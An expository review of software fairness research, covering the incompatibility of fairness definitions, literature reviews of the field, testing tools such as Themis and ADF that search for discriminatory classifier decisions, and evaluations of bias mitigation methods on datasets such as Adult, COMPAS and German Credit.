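Mathematics cannot settle which fairness definition to use, but it can help show who is harmed by each choice. Chouldechova considers a court that gives high-risk defendants the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference in average penalty between two groups then equals the difference between the maximum and minimum penalties multiplied by the gap in false-positive rates. She suggests that in this setting it may sometimes be better to give up predictive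 parity and equalise the error rates. In lending, a false positive is a loan to someone who will default, which harms the bank and may also harm the borrower, so the same argument does not apply directly.

The theorems also assume that the recorded outcomes are correct. Chouldechova points out that her data show only who was caught reoffending, and that American police clear only about 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19 per cent of property crimes. If police catch reoffenders in one group more often than in another, the measured error rates will be wrong. A lender has a similar problem, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Suppose that 20 of the 80 applicants in group B whom the lender counts as defaulters would really have repaid, and that it approved 4 of them, the same rate as for the rest of the 80. Group B then has 40 true repayers, of whom the lender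 approved 20. Its true-positive rate in B is 0.5, not the recorded 0.8, and the equal opportunity difference is 0.3 rather than the recorded zero.

The proofs concern exact rates in a whole population, but an engineer has to estimate them from a sample. Galhotra and colleagues use the standard formula for the margin of error, which is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tests. If 50 per cent of a sample of 100 applicants are approved, the margin is about ten percentage points either way at 95 per cent confidence. Reducing it to one percentage point takes about 9,600 applicants from each group.

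## What literature reviews show about definitions and growth

Proofs show which definitions of fairness can be satisfied at the same time, but finding out which ones researchers use, and how much research there is, requires collecting and counting papers. Four teams have done this for software fairness or a large part of it, and their reviews included 39, 164, 100 and 95 papers. The counts differ mostly because the teams searched in different places and for different things.

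### How a mapping study works

A *systematic mapping study* sorts the research on a subject into categories and counts the papers in each. It describes what researchers have worked on but does not check whether their findings are right. Nepomuceno and Petrillo explain their procedure in enough detail to follow.

They searched the computer science part of Scopus, a large index of academic publications, for papers whose title, abstract or keywords matched the *search string* "Software AND Fairness". Searches in August 2024 and September 2025 returned 1,722 papers, and screening titles and abstracts left 305. They then applied written rules, keeping only peer-reviewed papers in English that were at least eight pages long, mainly about fairness and not themselves surveys. That left 87. Finally, they checked the works that these papers cite and the later works that cite them, a method called *snowballing*.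 Three rounds added eight papers, for a total of 95.

The reviewers created the categories by reading ten randomly chosen papers and grouping the recurring terms, then extended the list as they read the rest. A paper can belong to several categories, so the counts often add up to more than 95.

Small choices in such a procedure can have large effects. The eight-page minimum excludes Brun and Meliou's six-page call to action and Verma and Rubin's seven-page comparison of definitions. Snowballing could add few of the papers that the search had missed, because Nepomuceno and Petrillo accepted a new paper only if it also contained the words "software" and "fairness". This excluded papers that wrote of "discrimination" in "classifiers" instead.

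### Four searches

De Souza Santos and colleagues manually searched ten years of software engineering literature (2014 to 2023) instead of using a database. They list four conferences and three journals, and kept 39 papers, 29 of them from two conferences. They excluded papers that proposed a tool without discussing the problem in depth, and they name the choice of venues as their main limitation. Their list does not include ASE or ISSTA, two software engineering conferences where other researchers presented well-known fairness testing tools.

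Soremekun and colleagues searched more widely, combining leading venues in software engineering, security, machine learning, vision and language with the specialist fairness conferences and a keyword search. They found 420 papers from 64 venues and kept 164 of them. The October 2025 journal version still reports 164, so its counts appear to stop in early 2022, when the team finished collecting papers.

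Chen and colleagues looked only for papers on fairness testing. In March 2023 they paired "fair", "bias" and "discrimination" with 16 other terms and ran the 48 searches in the computer science index DBLP, which returned 7,674 hits, 67 of them relevant. Snowballing found 25 more papers, and researchers they sent a draft to pointed out another eight. The 48 searches had missed a third of the final 100 papers, which suggests that a single two-word search would miss many more.

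| Review | Where it searched | Up to | Papers kept | Left out by rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Souza Santos and colleagues | Selected software engineering venues, by hand | End of 2023 | 39 | Tool papers with little discussion |
| Soremekun and colleagues | 64 venues in eight fields | Early 2022 | 164 | Software that does not learn |
| Chen and colleagues | DBLP, 48 searches | Spring 2023 | 100 | Software without machine learning; anything but testing |
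| Nepomuceno and Petrillo | Scopus, one search | September 2025 | 95 | Papers under eight pages; surveys |

The effect is easiest to see in fairness testing, which all four reviews cover. Soremekun and colleagues put 20 papers in this category, de Souza Santos and colleagues 22, Nepomuceno and Petrillo 38, and Chen and colleagues 100. The counts differ partly because of the reviews' dates and partly because of how they categorize papers. Chen and colleagues treat a program that looks for bias in training data as a test, whereas Soremekun and colleagues list 30 studies of biased datasets under a separate heading.

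The four totals are also not independent, because some papers are counted in more than one review. The 2017 paper by Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, for example, is in at least three of the collections. Any agreement between the reviews is therefore partly due to this overlap.

### Which definitions researchers use

Of the 39 papers that de Souza Santos and colleagues collected, 29 define fairness in terms of individuals and groups. Eight define it in terms of the implementation, such as the model, the metric or the techniques for building a fairer system. Two offer no structured definition.

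Two reviews differ on the balance between group and individual fairness. Nepomuceno and Petrillo found 56 papers on group fairness, 36 on individual fairness and two on causal fairness, and concluded that group fairness dominates. Chen and colleagues found an even split, with 46 per cent of papers on each and 8 per cent on both.

Both results can be right, because the definition of fairness a paper uses depends heavily on its purpose. In Nepomuceno and Petrillo's tables, group fairness appears for 24 of the 29 papers that propose methods and algorithms, but for only one of the 13 that propose ways of testing or verifying. Reducing a disparity between groups requires a way to measure it, which group fairness definitions provide. A test generator suits individual fairness because it can create two applicants who differ only in sex, a pair that real data rarely contain. Group fairness will therefore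 be more common in a collection with many mitigation papers.

The classification is also rough. Few papers stated a definition, so Nepomuceno and Petrillo often had to infer one from the measure. They list the Galhotra paper only under causal fairness, although it also defines and measures a group score.

*Fairness Across Fields* reviews 45 literature reviews of software fairness, published from 2017 to 2025. All 45 treat fairness as the absence of discrimination in how a system distributes its results. Nineteen also require a fair process, meaning one that is impartial and consistent, and nineteen treat fairness as a formal property of the system. The agreement on outcomes is strong, but the search required the phrase "software engineering", which favoured reviews from that discipline.

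Definitions of this kind can become disconnected from the harm that motivates them. De Souza Santos and colleagues found no explicit example of discrimination in 15 of the 39 papers they reviewed. Five of the 39 discussed legal concerns as an effect of unfair software, while 16 discussed the reinforcement of stereotypes and 12 discussed reduced accuracy.

### Late stages, early stages and readiness

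Nepomuceno and Petrillo report that research concentrates on post-processing, with 45 papers, against 33 on pre-processing and 30 on in-processing. The post-processing figure mostly reflects how often people test trained models, not a preference for adjusting their outputs, because Nepomuceno and Petrillo count anything that happens after training as post-processing. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) uses the term in the ordinary way, only for bias mitigation. Nepomuceno and Petrillo assign 33 of their post-processing papers to the testing stage of development, and 21 do not appear in their list of papers that mitigate bias.

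Their finding that early stages receive little attention is better supported. Forty-six papers deal with implementation and 38 with testing, but only seven deal with planning, when a client and a developer would agree on what fairness requires. Seven papers cover deployment and nine cover maintenance. Thirteen papers consider bias from the decisions of the people involved, while 64 consider bias in the model. Soremekun and colleagues, using a different search, found only four papers on requirements among 164.

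Some of this scarcity may come from how the reviews count papers. Nepomuceno and Petrillo cite a 2023 paper by Baresi, Criscuolo and Ghezzi on fairness requirements for software that uses machine learning, but at six pages it is excluded by their length rule. If requirements researchers tend to publish short papers, or to publish at their own conference, these reviews will undercount their work. This probably doesn't account for the whole gap between seven papers and 46.

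Nepomuceno and Petrillo also rated how close each proposal is to practical use on the European Commission's scale of *technology readiness levels*, which runs from 1 (only basic principles exist) to 9 (the technology is proven in operation). They placed 50 papers at levels 3 to 5 (a proof of concept, or validation at an early stage), 26 at levels 6 and 7, and 11 at levels 8 and 9. These add up to 87, the number of papers before snowballing, so the eight papers that snowballing added may have no rating. In 82 of the 95 papers, every author worked at a university or research centre.

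Such a rating is based on reading a paper, so it may miss a prototype that has entered a product since publication. Software repositories offer a separate check. Mim (2025), in *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering*, examined 62 open-source fairness projects for recent activity and found that developers were actively maintaining only 20. Some of the other 42 may be finished, but fairness tools need updates as the libraries and models around them change, and these projects showed no sign of such updates.

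### Did the field grow because of AI?

Nepomuceno and Petrillo suggest that the number of papers has risen because software and AI have spread through everyday life. Chen and colleagues link the beginnings of research on software fairness to the rapid adoption of machine learning in decision-making.

The publication dates fit the AI explanation. De Souza Santos and colleagues found one paper from 2017 and 13 from 2022. In the collection of Soremekun and colleagues, 152 of 164 papers date from 2017 or later, and 89 per cent of the testing papers that Chen and colleagues collected date from 2019 or later. The lack of earlier research also favours the AI explanation. In 1988 the commission published its findings on St George's, which gave engineers a documented case of discrimination by hand-written rules, but no field formed around it in the almost thirty years that followed.

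In two of the reviews, the share of papers about learned models is not evidence of what researchers were studying. Soremekun and colleagues removed papers on software that does not learn, and Chen and colleagues searched only for tests of machine learning software, so the share would have been 100 per cent in both reviews regardless. Nepomuceno and Petrillo's review is better evidence because their search string does not mention learning. Judging by the titles, the great majority of their 95 papers concern trained models or the data behind them. One exception is a study of the "next release problem", the choice among requirements that Finkelstein and colleagues had tackled for Motorola. This evidence is still imperfect, because the review's first research question is about fairness "in AI systems", which may have guided the screening.

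The growth in fairness papers could also be a by-product of growth in machine learning papers generally. Suppose, using invented totals, that software engineering venues published 20 papers on machine learning in 2017 and 260 in 2022, and that 5 per cent dealt with fairness in both years. That would give one fairness paper in 2017 and 13 in 2022, the figures that de Souza Santos and colleagues report, without individual researchers becoming more interested in fairness. The real totals would show whether this explains the growth, but none of the four reviews divides its counts by them. Chen and colleagues' searches give some idea of the scale, with 2,399 hits for the fairness terms combined with "learning" and 236 for the same terms combined with "software", but they do not break these down by year.

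More recent years are awkward for the simple version of the AI explanation. Sorting Nepomuceno and Petrillo's list by date gives this:

| Year | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to September) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 17 | 13 | 22 | 15 | 9 |

They expect the field to keep expanding, yet their count falls after 2023, just as the use of language models took off. The count by De Souza Santos and colleagues had already peaked in 2022. Research may have slowed, but it is at least as likely that the search now misses relevant papers. People who study stereotypes in a chatbot have little reason to put "software" in the abstract, and they often publish at language processing conferences. Only two of the nine titles from 2025 mention language models.

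Better counting would fix some of these problems, but it would not identify the cause of the growth. The press reports on COMPAS and on Amazon's delivery areas, the first fairness testing paper, the first workshop, a new academic conference on fairness and IBM's free toolkit all date from 2016 to 2018. Each could have drawn researchers in, and each would produce the same rising curve. Chen and colleagues also list six best-paper awards for work on fairness testing between 2017 and 2021, which give researchers a reason to enter the field regardless of events outside academia.

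AI could also have caused the growth in two ways. Learned models may have made discrimination by software more common or more visible, so that more people saw a need for research. Or machine learning may have made the research easier by supplying ready-made datasets, metrics and models that let a small team publish within months. The yearly totals are consistent with both explanations. To tell them apart, someone would have to compare areas of software that adopted machine learning at different times, or ask researchers why they took up the subject. The five papers that discuss legal concerns are of little help in explaining the growth, because a paper can describe a legal risk without the law having prompted it.

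### Is it a separate field in practice?

Software fairness research uses the same materials as machine learning research, so a sceptic may wonder whether it is anything more than machine learning research in another department. About half of the papers Nepomuceno and Petrillo reviewed (48) use the Adult Census Income dataset, 37 use German Credit and 30 use the COMPAS data. Scientists deposited the first two datasets in a public archive in the 1990s. The most common models are neural networks and logistic regression, with 31 papers each, and the most common metrics are average odds difference, statistical parity difference and equal opportunity difference. Chen and colleagues found that predicting income, credit risk and crime are the three most popular tasks in research on both fairness testing and bias mitigation.

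Fairness testing uses an even narrower range of data in software engineering than elsewhere. In software engineering venues, 79 per cent of fairness testing papers use tabular data, compared with 55 per cent of all fairness testing papers. Only 8 per cent deal with images, compared with 24 per cent overall. Software engineering researchers say they study real systems, yet they have relied more than AI researchers on small tables of past cases.

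Researchers usually reply that software fairness can share material with other fields and still make its own contribution to requirements, testing and repair. Many of the tests that Chen and colleagues describe depend on *metamorphic relations*, an idea older than fairness research. For example, a tester who does not know the sine of x can still check that a program gives the same answer for x and π − x. Similarly, a fairness tester can change only an applicant's sex and compare the two decisions. Researchers have extended this to numerical predictions, which may differ by no more than a set threshold, and to translations, which should stay roughly the same except for the altered words.

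This work has had some influence, at least inside the field. Nepomuceno and Petrillo list the ten approaches mentioned most often in the papers they reviewed. Five of them (Fair-SMOTE, Symbolic Generation, Adversarial Discrimination Finder, Fairway and Themis) first appeared at software engineering conferences. Four come from machine learning and statistics, including Reweighing, the most popular. The tenth is Aequitas. An audit toolkit and a test generator share that name, and Nepomuceno and Petrillo cite only the toolkit.

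However, AI researchers also work on testing. Of the 100 papers Chen and colleagues reviewed, 49 appeared in software engineering venues and 42 in AI venues. Soremekun and colleagues claim that most publications are in software engineering venues, but their figures do not support this. About a quarter of the papers in their survey appeared in those venues, and the share reaches only 48 per cent when data mining and database venues are included.

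The reply is therefore convincing for testing and fairly convincing for repair, where engineers have produced methods that others use as a standard of comparison. It is weak for requirements, on which the reviews found only a handful of papers. It is weakest for the study of whole systems, which is supposed to set software fairness apart. Chen and colleagues divide a machine learning product into its training data, the training program, the library that program uses, the model, and everything else, such as storage and user interfaces. They found many tests of models and a fair number of tests of data and training programs, but none of libraries or everything else. No paper in their collection therefore tests the part of a system where a fault like the database errors in E-Verify would occur.

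## Experiments on trained classifiers: finding and reducing discrimination

Most experiments in software fairness study a trained classifier without the databases and forms around it. Classifiers suit experiments well because a tester can run them thousands of times, change one input while keeping the rest fixed, or retrain them by another method and compare the results. Since 2017 researchers have used such experiments to search for discriminatory decisions and to measure how well repairs work.

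### How Themis runs a test

Themis, the tool that Galhotra and colleagues presented in 2017, needs no access to the inside of a program. The user supplies the program, a confidence level, an acceptable margin of error and an *input schema*, which lists the input fields and the values each can take. For a lending program, the schema might list two sexes, four races and ten income bands. To measure causal discrimination by race, Themis goes through these steps:

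1. It fills in every field at random from the schema and runs the program on this invented applicant.
2. It changes the applicant's race, leaves every other field alone and runs the program again.
3. If the decision changes, it counts the applicant as a case of discrimination. If not, it tries the remaining races.
4. After a minimum number of applicants, it computes the share of cases so far, p, and the margin of error, z × √(p(1 − p)/r). Here r is the number of applicants tested, and z depends on the confidence level (1.96 for 95 per cent).
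5. It stops when the margin falls below the user's limit, or when it reaches a maximum number of applicants.

If the program discriminates against about 10 per cent of applicants, Themis must test about 140 applicants to reach a margin of five percentage points and about 3,500 to reach a margin of one point. Without the minimum in step 4, Themis could stop after a single test, because p and the computed margin are both zero until it finds a first case.

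Themis can also search for combinations of fields whose score exceeds the user's threshold. There are 8,191 combinations of 13 fields, but Themis can skip some of them because adding a field never lowers the score. For example, if race alone exceeds the threshold, Themis doesn't need to test any other combination that includes race. In the evaluation, this shortcut cut the number of causal tests by a factor of 148 on average, though a few extreme cases dominate that average. For four of the 20 programs, it saved less than half of the tests.

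The two runs differ only in race, so race must have caused any change in the decision. Comparisons of real applicants usually support only a weaker conclusion, because applicants of different races also differ in many other ways.

### What Themis found

Galhotra and colleagues tested 20 classifiers that they had trained on two public datasets, Adult census data and German Credit data. Eight came from standard machine learning libraries. The other twelve came from four published methods for avoiding discrimination, each trained three times: on the census data to be fair by sex, on the census data to be fair by race, and on the credit data to be fair by sex. For five of the classifiers trained on census data, the table lists the group score (the gap in approval rates) and then the causal score.

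| Classifier | Race: group, causal | Sex: group, causal |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, designed to be fair by sex | 36.55%, 38.40% | 0.52%, 11.27% |
| Decision tree, designed to be fair by race | 2.28%, 1.78% | 5.84%, 5.80% |
| Naive Bayes, designed to be fair by sex | 2.43%, 2.91% | below 0.01%, below 0.01% |
| Naive Bayes, designed to be fair by race | 0.08%, 0.08% | 35.20%, 34.50% |
| Ordinary logistic regression | 0.02%, 2.80% | below 0.01%, below 0.01% |

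The decision tree designed to be fair by sex approved men and women at almost equal rates, but it reversed its decision for 11 per cent of applicants when only their sex was changed. It also discriminated heavily by race, which it was not designed to avoid. Except for logistic regression, the ordinary classifiers discriminated less than those designed to be fair. Galhotra and colleagues concluded that existing methods for fair design were insufficient.

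That verdict is a little harsh, because the special methods aimed at group fairness among real people, while Themis tested them for causal discrimination using invented people. If women in the census data have lower-paid occupations than men, a classifier can equalise approval rates only by favouring a woman over a man with the same occupation, which a causal test counts as discrimination. This conflict between definitions may explain part of the 11 per cent, but it does not explain why a decision tree designed to be fair by sex discriminates by race.

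The scores are estimates from samples, so small differences in the table mean little. Over all possible inputs, a program's group score cannot exceed its causal score, but for each of the two classifiers designed to be fair by race, the estimated group score is higher on at least one attribute.

Some of the worst results appeared only when Themis changed several attributes together. For one ordinary classifier, changing race alone reversed 0.05 per cent of decisions, so a team that tested only race would have passed it, but changing race, country or both reversed 98.1 per cent. The causal score counts an applicant if any variant gets a different decision, and dozens of countries offer many more chances of that than two sexes do.

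### Searching near the decision boundary

Random sampling works well for estimating how often a classifier discriminates, but it is a slow way to collect the many examples of discrimination a developer needs to retrain a model. The datasets in *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (2025) have between 9.2 million and about 4 quadrillion possible inputs.

A guided search uses the fact that discriminatory cases tend to lie close to the point where the decision changes. Suppose a lender's classifier approves anyone who scores at least 0.50 and adds 0.03 to every man's score. A woman who scores 0.40 would score 0.43 as a man, so both versions are rejected and the test finds no discrimination. If each extra income band adds 0.045, raising her income by two bands brings her score to 0.49 and the male version's to 0.52, so only the male version is approved. The same bias was present in her original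 application, but it was too small to change the decision.

*Automated Directed Fairness Testing* (Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay, 2018) presented Aequitas a year after Themis. Aequitas starts by sampling inputs at random. When it finds a discriminatory input, it searches nearby inputs for more. Up to 70 per cent of the inputs it generated were discriminatory.

ADF (Adversarial Discrimination Finder) also chooses the direction of the search. It works on neural networks, for which it can calculate a *gradient* with little computation. The gradient measures how much the output would change if each input changed slightly. *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes two phases. In the global phase, ADF takes starting records from different parts of the dataset and changes the protected attribute of each. If the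 decision stays the same, ADF uses the gradient to pick an unprotected field and a direction of change that should increase the difference between the two versions' predictions, then tries again. In the local phase, it makes minimal changes to each discriminatory record it has found to collect similar ones nearby.

On tabular data, ADF found about 25 times as many discriminatory inputs as Aequitas in the same time. Aequitas does not work on text, so Zhang and colleagues compared ADF with random word changes there, and ADF found 2.7 times as many. However, ADF needs access to the network's internal numbers, which a customer who has bought a finished product may not have.

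These counts measure the results of each tool's search, not how often the model discriminates in practice. Aequitas is designed to find discriminatory inputs, so if 70 per cent of the inputs it generates are discriminatory, it does not follow that the classifier discriminates against 70 per cent of applicants. Themis samples evenly, so its figure estimates the share of all possible inputs that are discriminatory, but not the share of real applicants who are affected.

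Developers can use the examples to repair a classifier by adding them to the training data with consistent outcomes and training it again. Udeshi and colleagues report that this improved fairness by up to 94 per cent, while Zhang and colleagues report average reductions in discrimination of 57 per cent on tabular data and 60 per cent on text. In *Explanation-Guided Fairness Testing through Genetic Algorithm* (2022), more than 97 per cent of the discriminatory inputs no longer caused discrimination after retraining, and accuracy on normal inputs hardly changed. But those inputs came from the same generator as the training examples, so a generator that searches elsewhere might still find many cases of discrimination.

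### Inputs that describe impossible people

The census data record each person's position in the household, such as "husband" or "wife". A test that changes only the sex of a married woman produces a man recorded as a "wife". No such record occurs in ordinary training data, so the classifier's decision for him may be close to arbitrary, and the developer would learn little from a changed decision about how the classifier treats real men and women. Galhotra and colleagues conceded in 2017 that changing only one of two correlated attributes, such as education and age, can create people unlike any in the real world.

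Guided search can make this worse because it also changes other fields. ADF keeps each field within its permitted range, but the combination can still be implausible, such as a 17-year-old with a doctorate. *Latent Imitator* (2023) argues that earlier generators, including ADF, cannot guarantee legitimate or natural inputs.

Its own remedy, a tool called LIMI, searches a *latent space*, the set of internal coordinates from which a generative model produces records like those it learned from. A random point in this space usually yields a plausible person, whereas random values in every field often do not. LIMI estimates where the classifier's decision changes within the latent space and tests points near there. It needs only the classifier's outputs. The starting records should therefore be more realistic, but the test still has to change the protected attribute by itself, so it can still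 produce an impossible record, such as a man who is still recorded as a wife. A generator trained on past customers may also never produce a rare but real kind of applicant.

Other replies make the experiment less precise. Themis can run on a list of records that represent a company's actual customers, and an earlier tool, FairML, changes correlated fields together. If age and education both change, the new record describes a more believable person, but a different decision no longer shows that age was the cause. Galhotra and colleagues acknowledge that changing correlated fields together finds discrimination that is more likely to occur in practice, but warn that it can hide other discrimination.

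The objection is weakest for a field such as race in a loan application, because almost any record remains possible after race is changed. A developer can also read a doubtful case to check it. The objection matters more for counts of discriminatory records, since nobody reads all 100,000 generated records before reporting a total.

### Repairs before, during and after training

The survey *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* covers 341 publications. Three well-known methods show how bias can be reduced at each stage.

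*Reweighing* acts before training. It gives each record a weight so that group and outcome are unrelated in the weighted data. Take the lender with 100 past applicants from each group, of whom 50 in group A and 20 in group B repaid. Overall 35 per cent repaid, so without any relation between group and repayment each group would have 35 repayers and 65 defaulters. The weights bring the counts to those figures:

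| Past applicants | Actual number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, repaid | 50 | 0.70 | 35 |
| A, defaulted | 50 | 1.30 | 65 |
| B, repaid | 20 | 1.75 | 35 |
| B, defaulted | 80 | 0.81 | 65 |

During training, an error about a repayer from B now counts two and a half times as much as an error about a repayer from A. The records themselves stay the same, which limits the loss of accuracy. Balancing the data this way does not guarantee balanced decisions, because the classifier's inputs still include postcodes and incomes that differ between the groups.

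*Prejudice Remover* acts during training, adding a penalty for discrimination to the error that a learning procedure normally minimises. Someone has to choose the size of this penalty. In a simplified version, suppose one model is wrong 20 per cent of the time and has an approval gap of 0.18, and another is wrong 23 per cent of the time and has a gap of 0.05. If the penalty is a tenth of the gap, the totals are 0.218 and 0.235, so training favours the first model. If the penalty is the whole gap, the totals are 0.38 and 0.28, so training favours the second.

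*Reject option classification* changes a trained classifier's decisions only where its scores are uncertain, for example between 0.4 and 0.6. Within that band, it approves applicants from the disadvantaged group and refuses the others. Two applicants who both score 0.45 and differ only in their group therefore get different decisions. This narrows the gap between the groups, but it is a fault under a causal discrimination test, so a team has to decide which kind of fairness it wants before it picks a repair.

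### How often mitigation works

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, ran the largest comparison up to that time. They tested 17 versions of 12 methods on eight tasks, such as predicting income from the census data with sex as the protected attribute. For each task they trained seven kinds of model, three traditional and four neural networks. One method could not run on two of the tasks, which left 938 combinations of method, task and model. They ran each combination 50 times, training on a random 70 per cent of the data each time and testing on the rest.

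Fairness improved significantly in 46 per cent of cases, averaged over four measures. The figure was 59 per cent for statistical parity, 52 per cent for equal opportunity and 50 per cent for average odds, but only 24 per cent for the difference between the groups' overall error rates. Predictive performance fell significantly in 53 per cent of cases, averaged over 11 measures. For accuracy, the figure was 66 per cent.

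Lower accuracy does not always make a program worse. Accuracy measures how often a program's predictions match the recorded outcomes, and if those outcomes reflect biased judgements, a fairer program has to disagree with some of them. At St George's, a program that corrected the panel's bias would have matched the panel's decisions less often.

Chen and colleagues also compared each method with a crude baseline, because making a classifier less accurate can itself narrow the gap between groups. A lender that refuses everyone, for example, has equal approval rates. The baseline comes from an existing tool, Fairea, which replaces 10 per cent of a model's decisions with the most common answer in the data, then 20 per cent, and so on up to 100, and records how fairness and accuracy change. A repair is worth having only if it loses less accuracy than the baseline for the same gain in fairness.

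By that standard, Reweighing did best. In 77 per cent of runs it either beat the baseline or improved both fairness and performance. *Learning Fair Representations*, which rewrites the data to obscure group membership, improved fairness most often, in 71 per cent of cases, but in 89 per cent it significantly reduced predictive performance, by a large margin relative to the variation between runs. Across all methods, 25 per cent of runs worsened both fairness and performance. Chen and colleagues counted single runs here without testing for significance, so some of that 25 per cent must be due to chance, but chance cannot explain why the worst method worsened both in 68 per cent of runs.

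One cause of failure is that a method can improve the fairness measure it targets but not others. When reject option classification was set to reduce statistical parity difference, it worsened both that measure and accuracy in only 1.3 per cent of runs. The same version worsened both average odds and accuracy in 22.6 per cent. The best overall method, Fairway, which removes ambiguous training records and then tunes the model for both fairness and accuracy, came first in just 30 per cent of comparisons. A developer therefore has to test several methods on the task at hand rather than choose one from a general ranking.

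### Who gains and who loses

The gap between two groups can shrink because results improve for the worse-off group, worsen for the better-off group, or worsen for both by different amounts. In earlier experiments on image recognition, the repaired models served every group worse, which philosophers call *levelling down*. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether this also happens with tables of personal data. They applied eight methods, five of them from recent software engineering research, to 32 tasks with one protected attribute. The table shows the number of significant changes among the 256 combinations of method and task.

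| Rate | Group | Rose | No clear change | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable decisions | Privileged | 19 | 104 | 133 |
| Favourable decisions | Unprivileged | 164 | 84 | 8 |
| True positives | Privileged | 19 | 107 | 130 |
| True positives | Unprivileged | 142 | 103 | 11 |
| False positives | Privileged | 17 | 122 | 117 |
| False positives | Unprivileged | 156 | 93 | 7 |

Levelling down was therefore rare. The repairs usually helped the disadvantaged group and harmed the privileged one, and those that closed the gap furthest tended to harm the privileged group most. Chen, Li and colleagues suggest that image models trained under a fairness constraint fit their training data almost perfectly and then fail on new images, whereas the models in their study behaved much the same on training data and new data.

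They call the pattern "zero-sum", which is too strong, because in a zero-sum game one side's gains equal the other's losses. Reweighing comes close, since it lowered the privileged group's average rate of favourable decisions from 0.489 to 0.446 and raised the other group's from 0.348 to 0.385. But adversarial debiasing lowered the privileged group's rate by 0.026 and raised the other group's by only 0.006, while a method that equalises error rates after training lowered the privileged group's rate by 0.024 and raised the other group's by 0.044. Nothing in the set-up forced a loss on anybody, because there was no limit on how many people the classifiers could approve.

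The changes are also small in absolute terms, although Chen, Li and colleagues describe many of them as large effects. Their measure of effect size compares repeated runs with and without the repair. If nearly every run with the repair gives a lower rate than nearly every run without it, the effect counts as large, even when the difference is one or two percentage points.

Chen, Li and colleagues then tried a variant that avoids the losses by applying MirrorFair, the strongest of the eight methods, only to the disadvantaged group and keeping the original decisions for everyone else. Compared with ordinary MirrorFair, the privileged group got more favourable decisions in 19 of 32 tasks, and the disadvantaged group did equally well in 31. Accuracy was similar. The gap in favourable decisions between the groups was wider in 16 tasks and narrower in one. The researchers see this as a defect of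 the usual metrics, which ignore how well each group does in absolute terms.

The variant succeeds by approving more people. It raised the overall rate of favourable decisions by 0.033, compared with 0.023 for ordinary MirrorFair. A lender with spare funds might accept that increase, but a medical school with a fixed number of places cannot admit more applicants.

### Several protected attributes at once

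Most repairs deal with one attribute at a time, and as the Themis results showed, a classifier can become fairer by sex while discriminating by race. Chen, Li and colleagues therefore tested seven methods on 12 further tasks with two attributes, which divide people into four groups, such as white men and non-white women. Across the 84 combinations of method and task, the most favoured group's rate of favourable decisions fell in 41 and rose in 15, while the least favoured group's rate rose in 57 and fell in four. The effect on the second most favoured group, whose members may be privileged by race and disadvantaged by sex, was unpredictable, as its rate rose in 23 combinations and fell in 25.

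d'Aloisio, Hort and colleagues (2026), in *FairRF*, offer the developer a choice of classifiers instead of a single repaired one. FairRF trains many random forests, a type of model that combines the votes of many decision trees, and varies both their settings and the training data. In each version it reverses the protected attribute in between 10 and 100 per cent of the training records, for example by recording men as women. At 50 per cent, the recorded sex is pure noise and the model has no reason to use it. At 100 per cent, the model learns everything with the sexes swapped and then treats real women as it would have treated men.

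An evolutionary search keeps the most promising versions and recombines them over 25 generations. FairRF then presents every version that no other version beats on both accuracy and statistical parity, and the client chooses among them. The 2008 study of Motorola's requirements handled competing ideas of fairness in a similar way.

Results on single attributes were mixed. In the COMPAS data on reoffending, FairRF cut the gap between men and women from 0.170 with an ordinary random forest to 0.088, and accuracy rose slightly. For race, the gap stayed at 0.150. In tests by d'Aloisio and colleagues, reweighing did better than FairRF on statistical parity, and a method that adjusts error rates after training did better on average odds, but FairRF was more consistent across measures.

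d'Aloisio and colleagues also report that FairRF had lower recall than ordinary classifiers and attribute this to the pursuit of fairness. The comparison looks unsound. For every ordinary classifier in their results, recall equals accuracy, which happens when the average gives each class a weight in proportion to its size. FairRF's figures don't have this property, so the two sets of results probably use different averages.

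On combined attributes, FairRF beat FairHOME, the leading specialised method, on every pair of performance and fairness measures, but this evidence comes from only three datasets and one competitor. Half of the fairness measures compare the best-treated and worst-treated subgroups, which is a sensible test. The other half average over subgroups. The averaged formula that d'Aloisio and colleagues print for statistical parity is just the average approval rate, so a classifier could get a perfect score on it by refusing everybody.

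### The datasets behind the results

The 2022 comparison, *Software Fairness Dilemma* and *FairRF* all use the same five datasets: Adult, COMPAS, German Credit, a Portuguese bank's marketing records and an American survey of medical care. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent studies would be. Chen and colleagues cite a finding that 90 per cent of fairness papers use even fewer datasets, three at most.

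The three most popular datasets have particular weaknesses.

- **Adult** contains 45,222 usable records from the 1994 US census, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. No institution makes that decision about anyone. Researchers treat a prediction of high income as a favourable outcome, although nobody receives anything as a result. American prices have also more than doubled since 1994, so the threshold now marks a different part of the population.
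- **COMPAS** describes about 6,170 defendants from one county in Florida. As Chouldechova noted, its outcomes show only who was caught reoffending.
- **German Credit** has only 1,000 records, includes no information on race, and merges sex and marital status into one field. A typical test set holds 300 people, fewer than 100 of them women. If about 70 per cent of each sex get a good rating, the gap measured in one such test is uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way. FairRF's improvement on this task, from a gap of 0.061 to 0.046, is far smaller than that.

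Running an experiment 20 or 50 times does not solve the last problem, because each run divides the same 1,000 people differently. A significant result shows that the repair works reliably on these people, but not that it would work on the next 1,000 applicants.

The balance of outcomes in the data also affects how well repairs work. In the 2022 comparison, repairs achieved the worst trade-offs on the bank marketing data, where 87 per cent of records have the same outcome, and better ones on COMPAS, where the outcomes are almost evenly split. In many practical tasks, such as fraud detection, outcomes are even less balanced than in the bank data.

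Within these limits, the experiments establish cause and effect. When two models are trained on the same records and only one of them uses Reweighing, a consistent difference between them is due to Reweighing. But the experiments measure only the classifier's output and not harm to people, which also depends on what happens afterwards. A loan officer may overrule the score, a refused applicant may borrow elsewhere on worse terms, and the bank may later retrain the model on the customers it accepted.

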